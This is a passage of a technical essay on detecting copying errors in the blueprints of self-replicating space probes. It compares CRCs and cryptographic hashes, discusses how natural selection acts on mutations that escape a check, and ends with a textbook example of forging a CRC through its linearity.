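Using blocks also brings back the problem of order. If each check value travels with its block, two blocks can be swapped and both will still pass. Checking each block against its own entry in a fixed list prevents this. Including the block's number in the data that the CRC covers also prevents it, much as Koopman and colleagues suggest for messages sent in pieces.

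Some systems add another CRC over all the data. It should use a different generator from the block CRCs. An error that a block's CRC misses is a multiple of that block's generator, and it is still a multiple within the entire blueprint, so a second CRC with the same generator would miss it too.

### When errors are not independent

A figure like 10⁻⁴⁸ depends on the assumption that every bit flips independently of the others. Sheinwald and colleagues note that errors on communication lines and recording media mostly come in bursts, and that a quoted bit error rate is often the rate of bursts multiplied by their average length. If bursts average three bits, an error rate of 10⁻¹² means a third as many error events as the calculation assumes, but each event flips an average of three bits.

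A CRC reliably detects some clusters of flipped bits. A particle that strikes a memory chip where four cells meet can flip all four, two in one row and two in the next. If each row holds 256 bits stored in order, the four cells lie within a 258-bit stretch of the data. CRC-32 detects every error of up to five bits that falls within 268 bits, even when the data as a whole is much longer, so it detects this four-bit error. The polynomial 0x90022004 extends the same protection to rows of nearly 32,000 bits.

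The guarantee can also fail when each block begins with a field that gives its length. A single flip that shortens the stated length makes the machine look for the check value in the wrong place and compare the shortened data with 32 unrelated bits. These may match by chance, so one flip can escape a check that was supposed to catch five. FlexRay, a communication standard for cars, protects the length with a separate CRC in a fixed position. A blueprint can avoid the problem by giving all blocks the same preset length.

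A CRC can also miss a memory fault that turns both the data and its check value to zeros, however many bits change. In the worked example, 0000000 is a valid codeword because dividing zero by the divisor leaves no remainder. Extra zeros at the front of the data can go unnoticed for the same reason. Starting the calculation from a fixed nonzero value fixes both problems and doesn't affect the detection of ordinary bit flips.

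Putting bits in the wrong order can weaken a correct CRC without anyone noticing. FireWire, a standard for connecting computer equipment, uses CRC-32, which should catch every error burst of up to 32 bits. But FireWire sends the bits of each byte in the opposite order from the one it uses to compute the CRC. A burst on the wire is therefore more spread out in the calculation, and Koopman and colleagues report that FireWire is guaranteed to catch only bursts of up to 25 bits.

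Bits can also be inserted or lost, which *Cyclic Redundancy Checks and Error Detection* (2022) identifies as a challenge for CRCs. Losing one bit shifts every bit after it, so a single error can look like thousands of flipped bits. The Controller Area Network, which links components in cars, has a weakness of this kind. The sender inserts an extra bit after a run of identical bits, and the receiver removes it. Two flipped bits can make the receiver keep an inserted bit as data and remove a data bit instead, which shifts the bits in between without changing the total length. An aviation standard based on this network stated that its CRC would detect every five-bit error, but two flipped bits could go undetected.

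Encryption multiplies errors in a similar way, since one flipped bit in the encrypted data can change any number of bits in the decrypted data. A CRC computed before encryption is therefore not guaranteed to detect even a single flipped bit in the encrypted data. If a blueprint is stored encrypted, the CRC should cover the encrypted bits.

### Errors in real networks

Two sets of measurements, taken more than twenty years apart, show how much real errors differ from independent bit flips. Jonathan Stone and Craig Partridge collected damaged Internet packets for a conference paper in 2000. Each packet carried a simple additive checksum from the sending computer, and a CRC protected it on each link. In *What should e2e protocols know about lower layers?*, Stone (2001) quotes Partridge as recalling that some computers damaged about one packet in a hundred. Their faulty network adapters corrupted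 the data after the computer had calculated the checksum but before the adapter calculated the CRC. The CRC therefore matched the damaged data, and only the much weaker checksum could reveal the error.

The adapters are long obsolete, and the rate can't be used to estimate one for probes. But a probe that computed a new check value from a damaged copy would make the same mistake, however strong its CRC.

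Stone later reanalysed the same packets, comparing each damaged packet with the undamaged one that the sender transmitted afterwards. In *Really End-to-end or CRC vs everything else?*, Stone writes that the data "bluntly rejects" the traditional assumption about errors on links. The same discussion lists mixed-up and truncated buffers, transposed data and missing bytes or words, as well as plain bit errors. Most of these come from software and circuits that move data, and a replicator also has to move data every time it copies its blueprint.

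In 2024, Mohit Balany and Craig Partridge set up a Wi-Fi network, disturbed its signal with aluminium foil, and captured 1,900 transmission errors. According to their abstract, reproduced in Koopman's *32-bit CRCs might be insufficient for WiFi* (2024), engineers chose CRC-32 in the 1970s after studying packets of about 2,000 bits in which the spacing of errors followed a simple random model. Packets today are often at least four times as long, and the measured errors do not fit the model. Balany and Partridge conclude that "a considerable fraction of errors could slip past IEEE CRC-32".

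This does not mean that a considerable fraction did slip past. Koopman says the errors went beyond the Hamming distance of CRC-32, so the CRC was no longer certain to catch them. If such errors behave like random data, CRC-32 would still miss only about one in four billion, and a sample of 1,900 is far too small to measure that rate. Koopman also objects that the study did not test any other 32-bit CRC, although some do better against bursts with only a few flips scattered over a longer span. The generator 0x90022004, for example, catches any five flips in a block of 32,738 bits. Koopman was not surprised that radio was a hard case, because it is much more prone to errors than copper or optical fibre. This difficulty affects a probe that receives updates from home by radio, but not a parent that copies its blueprint to its offspring over a cable.

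A better generator polynomial does not help when a fault scrambles a whole block. Suppose a defective memory controller scrambles one block in one of every billion copies. Over 10¹¹ copies, that makes 100 scrambled blocks, each with one chance in 4.3 billion of passing a 32-bit CRC. The expected number of undetected scrambled blocks is 2×10⁻⁸, which is about 20 times the limit of 10⁻⁹ and more than 10²³ times the expected number of blocks with six independent flips. Any 32-bit check would give about the same result, but adding a second, unrelated 32-bit check would reduce the expected number to 5×10⁻¹⁸.

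## Cryptographic hashes against random errors

A longer check value helps more against scrambled blocks than a better generator does. The longest check values in common use come from cryptographic hashes. A cryptographic hash is a public function with no key, designed to make it infeasible to find two inputs with the same output, or digest. SHA-256, one of the most widely used, produces a 256-bit digest, eight times as long as a CRC-32.

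### How SHA-256 works

*Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012), from the US standards agency NIST, defines the hash for any input shorter than 2⁶⁴ bits, which is more than two billion times the length of the blueprint.

The first step pads the data to a multiple of 512 bits. It adds a single 1, then enough zeros to leave 64 bits free at the end of a block, and writes the original length there. If each number in the toy blueprint 12, 7, 30, 2 takes eight bits, the data is 32 bits long. Padding adds a 1, 415 zeros and the length, 32, which fills one block. The gigabyte fills exactly 15,625,000 blocks, so its padding fills an additional block.

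SHA-256 then works through the blocks in order, keeping a running state of eight 32-bit words. The starting state is a set of fixed nonzero numbers, taken from the square roots of the first eight primes. For each block, the function first expands the block's sixteen 32-bit words to 64, making each new word from four earlier ones. It then copies the state into eight working words, a to h, and puts them through 64 rounds, using one word of the expanded block (W) in each. A round computes two sums, which wrap round at 2³²:

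```
T1 = h + Σ1(e) + Ch(e, f, g) + K + W
T2 = Σ0(a) + Maj(a, b, c)
```

Σ0 and Σ1 each rotate a word by three different amounts and take the exclusive-or of the results. Ch uses each bit of e to choose between the matching bits of f and g. Maj gives the majority bit of a, b and c at each position. K is a constant that differs from round to round. After computing T1 and T2, the function moves every word one place along, so that a becomes b, b becomes c and so on, and the old h drops out. It sets the new a to T1 + T2 and adds T1 to the word that moves from d to e.

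Suppose radiation flips one bit of the first word in a block. T1 changes in the first round, so a and e both change. In the second round, Σ0 and Σ1 copy each changed bit to three positions, and carries in the additions can spread the change further. The flipped bit also affects later rounds through the expansion, which mixed it into later words. After 64 rounds, about half the bits of the working words will typically differ from those computed for the undamaged block.

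Finally, the function adds the working words to the state it had before the block. The result is the starting state for the next block. This chaining carries a change in one block into all the later ones. The digest is the eight words of the state after the last block, placed side by side. Hashing the gigabyte takes 1,000,000,064 rounds.

### Treating the digest as a random choice

SHA-256 is deterministic, so the same blueprint always has the same digest. But nobody knows how to predict a flipped bit's effect on the digest without running the calculation. Cryptographers therefore often model a good hash as a random function, which gives each possible input a fixed n-bit output chosen at random, with all 2ⁿ values equally likely.

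The founding digest is the digest of the original blueprint, which the designers fix before launch. A corrupted blueprint is a different input, so its digest is a separate random draw from 2ⁿ possible values, only one of which matches the founding digest. The undetected fraction is therefore 2⁻ⁿ, however many bits are wrong and wherever they are.

Chaining makes SHA-256 slightly worse than the model. If damage in an early block changes the state, the damaged and undamaged calculations can still reach the same state by chance after any later block, and they then stay identical to the end if the remaining blocks are sound. Damage confined to the first block has about 16 million chances to go undetected in this way, which raises the undetected fraction from about 10⁻⁷⁷ to 10⁻⁷⁰. Both fractions are far below what the budget requires.

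A CRC is guaranteed to detect any error of up to some number of flipped bits, but a hash has no such guarantee. A 32-bit random function misses, on average, one single-bit error in 4.3 billion. The blueprint has 8 billion bits, so on average about two of them could each flip alone without changing the digest, while every CRC in the previous section would detect either flip.

With a 256-bit digest, the missing guarantee matters much less. There are about 4×10⁶⁵ ways to flip seven bits of the gigabyte. Under the random-function model, even allowing for chaining, the chance that even one of these errors, or any smaller one, would leave the digest unchanged is less than 1 in 10,000. SHA-256 therefore very probably catches every error of up to seven flips in this blueprint, but nobody can prove it, whereas the equivalent for a CRC can be proved in a few lines of algebra. Koopman and colleagues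 suggest that such a guarantee would in theory conflict with security, because it would form a predictable pattern in the output.

*FITS Checksum Proposal* (2012), written for a file format that astronomers use, points out that a 32-bit checksum and a 32-bit CRC detect the same fraction of all possible errors. If the CRC is better at catching some patterns, it must be worse at catching others. For example, the three-bit CRC worked out by hand in the previous section misses none of the 28 errors with one or two flips, but it misses 7 of the 35 errors with three flips, which is a fifth, compared with an eighth for a random function. This tradeoff is worthwhile when errors with few flips are much more common than errors with many, as they are when bits flip rarely and independently.

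### Koopman's case against hashes

In his March 2024 blog post *Why To Avoid Hash Algorithms If What You Really Need Is A Checksum*, Koopman argues that a hash is usually the wrong tool for detecting random faults. Hash designers aim to mix bits thoroughly, not to guarantee that flipping a few bits always changes the output.

Koopman tested this by simulating independent bit flips at an error rate of 10⁻¹² and comparing Murmur3, a 32-bit hash, with several 32-bit checksums. Murmur3 caught every single-bit error and missed about one in 2³² larger errors, so its Hamming distance was 2. The ones' complement checksum, which adds the lost carry back in, did worse. The others, including Koopman's own and a dual-sum checksum like Fletcher's, did better because they caught at least every two-bit error. Koopman did not plot CRCs but says they would do at least as well as the best of these checksums.

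Murmur3 detects single bit flips because every step of its calculation is reversible. If one 32-bit block changes, the running value changes, and no later step can make the old and new values equal. SHA-256 lacks this property because it reduces each 512-bit block and a 256-bit state to 256 bits.

Even this small guarantee makes a large difference at 32 bits. At a bit error rate of 10⁻¹⁵, nearly all of the 800,000 corrupted copies have a single wrong bit. The expected number of corrupted copies that a 32-bit random function would miss is 2×10⁻⁴, about 190,000 times the limit of 10⁻⁹. Murmur3 could miss only the three or so copies with more than one wrong bit, so its expected number of misses is 7×10⁻¹⁰, which just meets the limit.

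Murmur3 is not a cryptographic hash, but that does little to weaken Koopman's argument. Koopman expects other good hashes to have a Hamming distance of 2 or possibly 1. Koopman and colleagues had already suggested that cryptographic hashes would probably behave like a random function, with a Hamming distance of 1. A cryptographic hash truncated to 32 bits would probably do worse than Murmur3 in the same test.

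A hash that mixes its input thoroughly can still outperform a checksum, even without a guarantee of catching particular errors. Koopman and colleagues calculate that a 32-bit random function does better than exclusive-or and addition checksums, because those checksums miss so many double flips, even though they catch every single flip. At an error rate of 10⁻⁶, Fletcher's checksum beats the random function only for data up to about eight kilobytes.

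The differences also shrink when faults damage many bits. *Addressing multiple bit/symbol errors in DRAM subsystem* (2019) tested two non-cryptographic hashes and two CRC-32s, each covering 72 bytes of data and address, on simulated memory chip faults and found no difference between the four for any type of fault. This is weak evidence that they are equally good, since it would take billions of trials to measure a miss rate of one in four billion. The designers chose a CRC because it was simple and guaranteed to catch any five bit flips.

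The main limit of Koopman's comparison is that every check in it has 32 bits. It is a good argument against replacing a 32-bit CRC with a 32-bit hash. The blog post *CRCs vs Hash Functions* also warns against using hashes in place of CRCs, and singles out the case where somebody truncates a digest to the size of a CRC. But a designer who chooses SHA-256 would normally keep all 256 bits.

### What a longer digest gains

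The table compares hashes of different widths with two of the CRC arrangements from the previous section. In the first column of results, all 10¹¹ copies arrive heavily corrupted. In the second, independent flips at a rate of 10⁻¹⁵ corrupt 800,000 copies.

| Check | Expected escapes, all copies heavily corrupted | Expected escapes, 800,000 copies corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit hash | 23 | 2×10⁻⁴ |
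| 64-bit hash | 5×10⁻⁹ | 4×10⁻¹⁴ |
| 128-bit hash | 3×10⁻²⁸ | 2×10⁻³³ |
| 256-bit hash | 9×10⁻⁶⁷ | 7×10⁻⁷² |
| One CRC-32 over the gigabyte | 23 | 4×10⁻¹⁰ |
| 0x90022004 over blocks of 32,738 bits | 23, if one block per copy is scrambled | below 4×10⁻⁵⁰ |

The values in the four hash rows come from the random-function model. For the two CRCs, the values in the first column are for damage that is itself random, in which case any 32-bit check misses one error in 2³². Their values in the second column come from the guarantees in the previous section.

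When bit flips are rare and independent, a 32-bit CRC is about 500,000 times less likely to miss an error than a 32-bit hash, as Koopman's argument implies. Under the same conditions, a 64-bit hash is about 9,000 times less likely to miss an error than the single CRC-32, even though it isn't guaranteed to detect any particular error. The block CRC is even less likely than the 64-bit hash to miss independent flips, but it loses this advantage if a fault scrambles a block.

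If every copy arrived heavily corrupted, a 64-bit digest would allow five times as many escapes as the 10⁻⁹ limit permits, and 67 bits would meet the limit. For one copy per star in 20 billion galaxies, 101 bits would be enough. Going from 128 bits to 256 has no practical value against noise, because the circuit that compares the digests is far more likely to fail than the digests are to match by chance at either width.

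### Are hashes useful only against tampering?

Engineers often recommend checksums and CRCs to detect accidental corruption and cryptographic hashes to detect deliberate modification. *Large-Block Modular Addition Checksum Algorithms* (2023), for instance, calls checksums "inherently insecure" and intends them only for accidental damage. This advice can make a hash seem unnecessary on a probe whose only threat is radiation.

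The cryptographic part of a hash, the difficulty of finding two inputs with the same output, matters only if somebody is looking for them. Researchers have constructed pairs of files with the same digest under SHA-1, an older hash with a 160-bit digest, and NIST's *Decision to Revise FIPS 180-4, Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2023) announced that the agency would remove SHA-1 from the standard. Radiation corrupts data at random, so SHA-1 would still leave only about 7×10⁻³⁸ expected escapes if all 10¹¹ copies arrived heavily corrupted.

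A 32-bit check may still be too narrow for random errors. The gain in the table comes from the width of the digest, so a good 128-bit non-cryptographic hash would have about the same expected escapes as a 128-bit cryptographic one. A 128-bit CRC would do as well against random data and would also catch every error burst of up to 128 bits.

Extra bits help only if the function uses them well. *Cyclic Redundancy Checks and Error Detection* describes a study, using data from Unix file systems, in which the Internet's 16-bit checksum performed no better than a 10-bit CRC.

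A cryptographic hash has one modest advantage over a wide CRC against accidents. The errors that a CRC misses follow a simple rule, and the exclusive-or of any two of them is another such error. The circuits that move and copy data also work by shifting and combining bits, so a defect in them might produce an error that the CRC misses more often than chance would. It is hard to imagine a defect that matched the 64 rounds of SHA-256. A designer who can't predict how the hardware will fail after centuries in space therefore has some reason to prefer the hash, even if attacks aren't a concern.

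### What each check costs

Btrfs, a Linux file system, lets users choose between four checks. Its documentation page *Checksumming* gives recent figures for the processor cycles each check needs for four kilobytes of data on a 3.6 GHz Intel processor. The last column gives the equivalent time for the gigabyte blueprint.

| Check | Bits | Cycles per four kilobytes | Time for the blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|
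| CRC-32C | 32 | 470 | 0.03 seconds |
| xxHash | 64 | 870 | 0.06 seconds |
| BLAKE2b | 256 | 10,000 to 14,500 | 0.7 to 1 second |
| SHA-256 | 256 | 7,600 to 78,000 | 0.5 to 5 seconds |

CRC-32C is a 32-bit CRC with a different generator from Ethernet's, and modern processors have a built-in instruction for it. xxHash is a fast non-cryptographic hash, and BLAKE2b is a cryptographic one. The ranges come from different programs that compute the same function. The fastest SHA-256 program takes 16 times as long as CRC-32C, and the slowest takes 166 times. *Selecting the next checksum for btrfs* reports an older test that used plain reference programs for the hashes, in which SHA-256 took about 61 times as long as a software CRC-32C, and SHA3-256, a newer standard hash, took about 167 times as long.

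These ratios hardly matter to a probe, though they do matter to a file system that checks every block it reads. A probe might hash its blueprint only once per offspring, after spending years building that offspring. Even if the probe also ran SHA-256 on the blueprint every day of a 500-year flight, the fastest program would need about 26 hours of computing in total, and the slowest about 11 days.

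The difference in circuitry is more noticeable. *FITS Checksum Proposal* notes that engineers designed CRCs for hardware built from exclusive-or gates and shift registers, which compute the check value as the data passes through. For the generator 0x90022004, a circuit that processes one bit at a time needs 32 one-bit registers and five exclusive-or gates. A straightforward SHA-256 circuit needs about 1,024 bits of registers: 256 for the state, 256 for the working words and 512 for the most recent sixteen words of the expanded block. It also needs 2,304 bits of stored constants and up to ten 32-bit additions per round.

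Radiation is more likely to hit a larger circuit. But a bit flipped during the calculation would almost always make a sound blueprint fail the check, which the probe could then repeat. A probe with a general-purpose processor could also avoid the extra circuitry by running SHA-256 in software.

A single digest covering the entire blueprint takes up only 32 bytes, compared with four for a CRC-32. Separate digests for blocks of 32,738 bits would let a probe recopy only the damaged blocks, but they would take up 7.8 megabytes, or about 0.8% of the blueprint, eight times as much as the block CRCs.

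## What natural selection does with errors that pass

A probe whose altered blueprint passes the check can reproduce. If it replicates faster than unaltered probes, its descendants will make up a growing share of the population. This is natural selection, which has produced eyes and wings without a designer, so it might seem able to get round a check as well as an intelligent tamperer could.

In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky quotes Perry Metzger, who thought that escaping Darwinian evolution would be like "trying to get rid of gravitation". Metzger held that selection follows wherever replicators compete for limited resources. Yudkowsky replied that the amount of selection matters, and that Price's equation gives it:

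change in average characteristic = covariance(relative fitness, characteristic)

Relative fitness is a machine's number of offspring divided by the average number. Suppose that 999 probes build two offspring each and one mutant builds ten. The mutant's share of the population rises from 0.1% to 0.5% in one generation, and after five generations its descendants outnumber the others. If all 1,000 probes have the same blueprint, the covariance between relative fitness and any blueprint trait is zero, and selection changes nothing. A check therefore limits selection by removing the variation that selection needs.

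### Passing the check and replicating faster

A tamperer looks for a change that both passes the check and improves the machine by the tamperer's standards. A random error's chance of passing is unrelated to its effect on replication, because passing depends on the arithmetic of the check, while replication speed depends on what the changed instructions do. If one error in a million speeds up replication, then so does about one in a million of the errors that pass. Natural selection multiplies the machines that carry those few errors, but it doesn't make the next error any more likely to pass.

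The tamperer who raised the toy blueprint's 2 to 10 kept the sum at 51 by lowering the filler by eight. Accidents would have to make both changes in the same copy. If only the 2 changes, the sum is 59 and the parent discards the copy. If only the filler changes, the machine would still work, but the sum is 43 and the parent discards that copy too. Living things often acquire such pairs of changes one at a time, because the first is harmless and persists until the second occurs. A check removes copies with a harmless first change along with the harmful ones, and a copy that almost passes leaves no more descendants than one that fails by a wide margin.

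Each later improvement must also pass the check. With a 32-bit random function, the probability that three successive changes all pass is about 10⁻²⁹, so an adaptation that needs hundreds of steps is practically impossible.

Natural selection can favor errors that a weak check misses, even if nothing searched for the gap. For example, an addition checksum passes every reordering of blocks. If copying faults often reorder blocks, altered probes will keep appearing, and those that replicate fastest will spread.

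### Why one escape can be enough

Yudkowsky's argument concerns complex adaptations, which require heritable variation and frequent births over many generations. A commenter on the essay pointed out that a disaster could take only one step. If machines replicate until a separate circuit stops them, a mutation that leaves one machine's offspring without a working circuit could start unlimited growth, with no further evolution.

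The altered blueprint has the right check value, so all its exact copies pass too. A mutant line with ten offspring per machine would produce 10¹¹ machines in its eleventh generation, whereas a line that doubles each time would need 37 generations. The expected number of escapes over the whole programme therefore has to be far below one, as in the budget's limit of 10⁻⁹. A low average rate is not enough, because even if only one copy in ten billion were an undetected mutant, the programme would still contain ten mutants, each able to found a line.

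Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, modelled what happens when mutant probes consume the originals as raw material:

```
dx/dt = αx − βxy − Bx
dy/dt = δxy − γy + Ay + Bx
```

Here x is the number of original probes and y the number of mutants. The originals multiply at rate α, and mutants consume them at a rate set by β. Mutants gain δ from consuming originals and A from other resources, and they break down at rate γ. B is the rate at which originals turn into mutants. An earlier model left out A, so the mutants starved whenever originals became scarce, and the two populations rose and fell in cycles. If A is greater than γ, the mutants keep multiplying even without originals to consume. Once y exceeds (α − B)/β, the originals decline towards extinction. A single past mutation is enough to cause this, even if B is zero.

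The coefficients are invented, and the model treats the probes as if they were all in one place. Wiley argues that predators could hardly catch probes that spread outward at top speed, because the predators must also stop to replicate. That might save the originals at the frontier, but the mutants could still take over the systems behind it.

Chen and colleagues also advise against a "kill" code that stops a probe from gathering resources when it no longer recognizes the originals as its own kind, because they think linking resource gathering to recognition would make a single mutation more likely to disrupt both. However, they aim to keep the number of probes growing and accept that mutants may replace the originals. A civilization that fears runaway probes has the opposite priority. A digest comparison also avoids the link they worry about, since it checks the stored bits before construction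 and doesn't depend on how the finished probe recognizes others.

### Recomputed values and the founding digest

A parent that recomputes the check value certifies earlier errors and allows evolution to proceed in small steps. In the toy blueprint, the number of offspring could rise from 2 to 3 in one generation and from 3 to 4 in a later one, and the new sums of 52 and 53 would make each blueprint valid. If every probe instead compares its copies with the founding digest, each of those steps has to go undetected in a comparison with the original.

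Freitas and Merkle describe a classification by Pavel Luksha that distinguishes a machine's similarity to its parent from its similarity to its first ancestor. A recomputed value can ensure only similarity to the parent, so small differences between parent and child can add up over generations to a machine very different from the first ancestor.

Zhang, Rajimwale and colleagues, in *End-to-end Data Integrity for File Systems*, demonstrated the problem in ZFS, a file system that stores each block's checksum in a separate parent block. ZFS detected all the corruption that they introduced on disk. They then flipped one bit in a changed block in memory, where such blocks can wait for up to 30 seconds before ZFS writes them to disk. ZFS computed a new checksum from the damaged block and saved both, so the block passed every later check. A file system has to compute new checksums because users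 change their files, but a blueprint that is supposed to stay the same never needs a new reference value.

### Errors in the checking program

Each probe builds its checker from the blueprint, so a copying error can disable the checker. If the checking program occupies one kilobyte and the bit error rate is 10⁻¹⁵, the expected number of copies with an error in that program is 0.8 per 10¹¹. A parent whose own checker is intact will reject such a copy like any other corrupted blueprint, even though the child's checker would have accepted it.

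Yudkowsky endorsed a suggestion from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organization, to encrypt a replicator's instructions so that one flipped bit scrambles everything after decryption. In the comments on his essay, one reader asked why a CRC or a fast hash wouldn't be enough. Another answered that a machine with a corrupted integrity check might still work, while one with a corrupted decryption routine couldn't read its instructions. The first replied that the parent would already have passed its own check, but then conceded that the parent's data could change after it was assembled.

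Such a fault might make the parent's running checker accept everything. The parent would still copy its intact stored blueprint, so the child would build a working checker and could find an error elsewhere in the copy on arrival. A line of unchecked probes would start only if a copying error also disabled the checker in the child's blueprint.

Suppose one parent in a thousand has a faulty running checker, and any error in the child's checking program disables that program. The expected number of unchecked lines is then 0.8 × 0.001, or 0.0008. This is 800,000 times the limit of 10⁻⁹ and far more than the expected number of chance matches with a 256-bit digest. If three processors had to approve each copy and failed independently at the same rate, the expected number of unchecked lines would fall to 8×10⁻¹⁰, just within the limit.

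Processors of the same design may not fail independently. *Cores that don't count* (Govindaraju, 2021) describes processor cores that passed their manufacturing tests and later made intermittent errors. Mukhanov, Barredo and colleagues call silent errors from defective processors "endemic at scale" in data centres, and say that software scans for them either have low coverage or take months. An error while computing a digest would usually cause a probe to reject a sound blueprint. An error in the final decision to accept or reject is more dangerous, because it could cause the probe to accept a corrupted one.

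Encryption has no single decision of this kind. Designers could get a similar benefit from a hash by encrypting an essential part of the blueprint, using the digest of the rest as the key. A probe with an error in the rest would compute the wrong key and could not read the essential part, even if its comparison routine were broken.

Damage can also occur after the last check. ZFS verifies a block when it reads it from disk, but does not recheck the copy it keeps in memory. A probe that left home with a verified blueprint would have 500 years to accumulate damage. It could check itself on arrival, but that would fail if the damage had disabled the checker. With five stored copies and a daily vote, the earlier estimate was 0.000005 corrupted blueprints over all flights. About one in a million of these would have damage in the checking program, so the expected number of such blueprints is 5×10⁻¹².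 Damage could still occur between the check on arrival and the construction of offspring, so a probe should check its blueprint again before building each one.

### Bacteria that lost their repair systems

If a line of probes lost its checker, its descendants could vary freely. An experiment with bacteria suggests that selection could then favour the line. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started 12 populations of *E. coli* from a single strain, and they have since gone through more than 73,000 generations. Six of them evolved defects in DNA repair, and *Changes in Intrinsic Antibiotic Susceptibility during a Long-Term Evolution Experiment* reports that their point mutation rates rose about a hundredfold.

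Maddamsetti and Grant (2020), in *Divergent Evolution of Mutation Rates and Biases in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment*, say that the repair defects likely spread because they were linked to highly beneficial mutations. Faulty repair was probably not an advantage in itself. A strain with poor repair produces more mutations, most of them harmful, but occasionally it produces a very useful one, and the descendants that inherit that mutation also inherit the defect.

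*Mutational Spectrum Drives the Rise of Mutator Bacteria* gives two conditions for a defect in error checking to spread with a useful mutation: useful mutations with large effects must be available, and the bacteria must not exchange genes, which could separate the mutation from the defect. Probes would probably meet the second condition. Freitas and Merkle quote Merkle's 1989 advice to leave sex out of artificial replicators because exchanging genes helps them evolve. The advice is sensible, but following it would also keep a broken checker attached to any mutation that helped its line spread.

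Repair defects appeared in four of the populations within the first 10,000 generations, which is also the number of generations in a line of probes that crosses 50,000 light years in short hops. However, a bacterium with defective repair can divide without passing any test, whereas a parent probe would compare the defective blueprint with the founding digest and reject it. The experiment is therefore a warning mainly for designs that rely on error correction alone. Even without such a test, mutation rates later fell in three of the six populations, and in one of them a reversal of the original mutation restored repair.

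### How many altered designs would still work

Most errors that escape detection would be harmless if nearly every altered blueprint built a broken machine. One reason to expect this, from Yudkowsky as quoted by Freitas and Merkle, is that human designers make large jumps and their designs "contain precise patterns that break easily". Evolved organisms, by contrast, often keep working after a small mutation because they descend from a long series of ancestors that each did. Ellery and Eiben add that direct descriptions of the finished machine are much more brittle than descriptions of a growth process, which tolerate mutations.

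Yudkowsky also asks whether anyone has audited a replicator's design against its probable mutations. A one-gigabyte blueprint has eight billion possible single-bit flips. If simulating each variant took one second, a thousand computers could finish the audit in about three months. Simulating all 3.2×10¹⁹ possible pairs of flips would take the same computers about a billion years.

In *Does self-replication imply evolvability?*, LaBar, Adami and Hintze (2015) used Avida, a computer system in which short programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. Among three billion random programs, they found 170 whose offspring could also replicate. They let each evolve for 1,000 generations with a mutation in about one birth in ten. Around 3% were "evolutionarily sterile", meaning their fitness did not double. Replication therefore doesn't guarantee evolvability, but nearly all the replicators did evolve.

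The result for a program written by a person was closer to Yudkowsky's expectation. In a longer test of whether programs could evolve new abilities, the standard hand-written ancestor did worse than all 58 random replicators of the same length. This is only one design, however, and it still gained new abilities in one of ten runs. A follow-up paper, *Evolvability Tradeoffs in Emergent Digital Replicators* (LaBar, Hintze and Adami, 2015), linked differences in evolvability to the structure of the programs' copying machinery, which a designer could choose.

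Ordinary software is less fragile than people tend to think. In *Software Mutational Robustness*, Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012) randomly deleted, copied or swapped pieces of code in 22 programs. On average, 36.8% of the altered versions still passed all their tests, and the figure was at least 21.2% for every program. These mutations rearranged existing code, so the percentages may not apply to bit flips.

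Neural networks tolerate bit flips especially well. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, flipped single bits in the weights and calculations of three language models. On the worst-affected task, the models' average accuracy fell by about five percentage points. In *Rotated Robustness* (2026), random flips, often many at once, caused a language model to collapse in 26 of 500 trials, and in most of the others it stayed near normal. Wiley imagines probes at least as intelligent as people. If network weights filled most of such a probe's blueprint, most single errors would probably leave it working.

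A mutated machine that still works isn't necessarily dangerous, but none of these experiments measures how often a mutation would remove a limit on replication, so the budget should still treat every error that passes the check as harmful. Lengthening the digest is also easier than making the design more fragile. Adding ten bits would reduce the expected harm about as much as making the design a thousand times less likely to survive mutation.

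### Whether designers would want immutable replicators

Another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay expected people to switch to replicators that can evolve, because those that can't are handicapped. An encrypted blueprint takes work to decrypt, and a machine that never changes can't adapt to new environments or to attackers. Someone else replied that fragile replicators would reduce the chance of an arms race in which every machine has to spend most of its resources on surviving the others.

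The resources a probe uses for checking matter little, but losing the ability to adapt is more serious. Selection cannot repair a mistake in the original design if every copy reproduces it exactly. The designers could send updates instead, but then the probes would need a way to accept deliberate changes while still rejecting accidental ones.

Wiley suggests that an intelligent parent could recognize a severely abnormal offspring. This might catch defects in the offspring's body or behaviour, but a copying error in the blueprint first affects the body of a grandchild, which the original parent may never meet.

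### The comparison with cancer

Wiley's comparison with cell divisions puts the risk of a galaxy-wide programme at 1/100,000 of one person's cancer risk. Even at face value, this is too high. If a person's lifetime cancer risk is 40%, roughly the American figure, the programme's risk is four in a million, which is 4,000 times the limit of 10⁻⁹.

Cancer risk also depends on the length of each line of cells, as well as the total number of divisions, because most cancers require several mutations to accumulate in one line. If three mutations are necessary, a line ten times as long is about a thousand times as likely to have all three. Probes that hop between neighbouring stars could form lines of 10,000 generations. If they recompute their check values, mutations can accumulate along those lines. Checking against the founding digest would stop nearly all of them at the first step. However, a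 single mutation might be enough to produce a runaway line of probes if it disabled the limit on replication.

The body's defences also differ from a probe's. Wiley mentions the detection of harmful cells, DNA repair and programmed cell death, which evolution refined over many generations of animals. Some of these work after a cell has become abnormal, whereas a mutant probe several light years from its nearest neighbour might meet nothing able to stop it. Wiley expects deliberate engineering to do much better than evolution, and the calculations for error correction and long digests support this for copying accuracy. If the checker works and the errors are accidental, those calculations justify much more confidence than the number of cell divisions does.

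## Why a deliberate change defeats a checksum, and when it defeats a hash

Unlike natural selection, an agent can deliberately adjust a blueprint to produce a particular check value. The tamperer did this with the toy blueprint by changing its filler to keep the sum at 51. The same method works on a CRC, even though a CRC looks much harder to defeat than a sum.

### Forging a CRC

The CRC worked out by hand had the data 1101, the generator 1011 and the check value 001. Flipping a given data bit always changes the check value by the same pattern, whatever the other bits are:

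| Flipped data bit | Change in the check value |
|---|---|
| First | 101 |
| Second | 111 |
| Third | 110 |
| Fourth | 011 |

If several bits flip, their patterns combine by exclusive-or, a property called linearity. Suppose an agent wants to turn the first bit from 1 to 0 but can't alter the stored check value. That flip changes the computed check value by 101. The patterns for the third and fourth bits, 110 and 011, also combine to 101, so flipping those two bits as well cancels the change. The data becomes 0110, and dividing 0110000 by 1011 leaves 001, as before.

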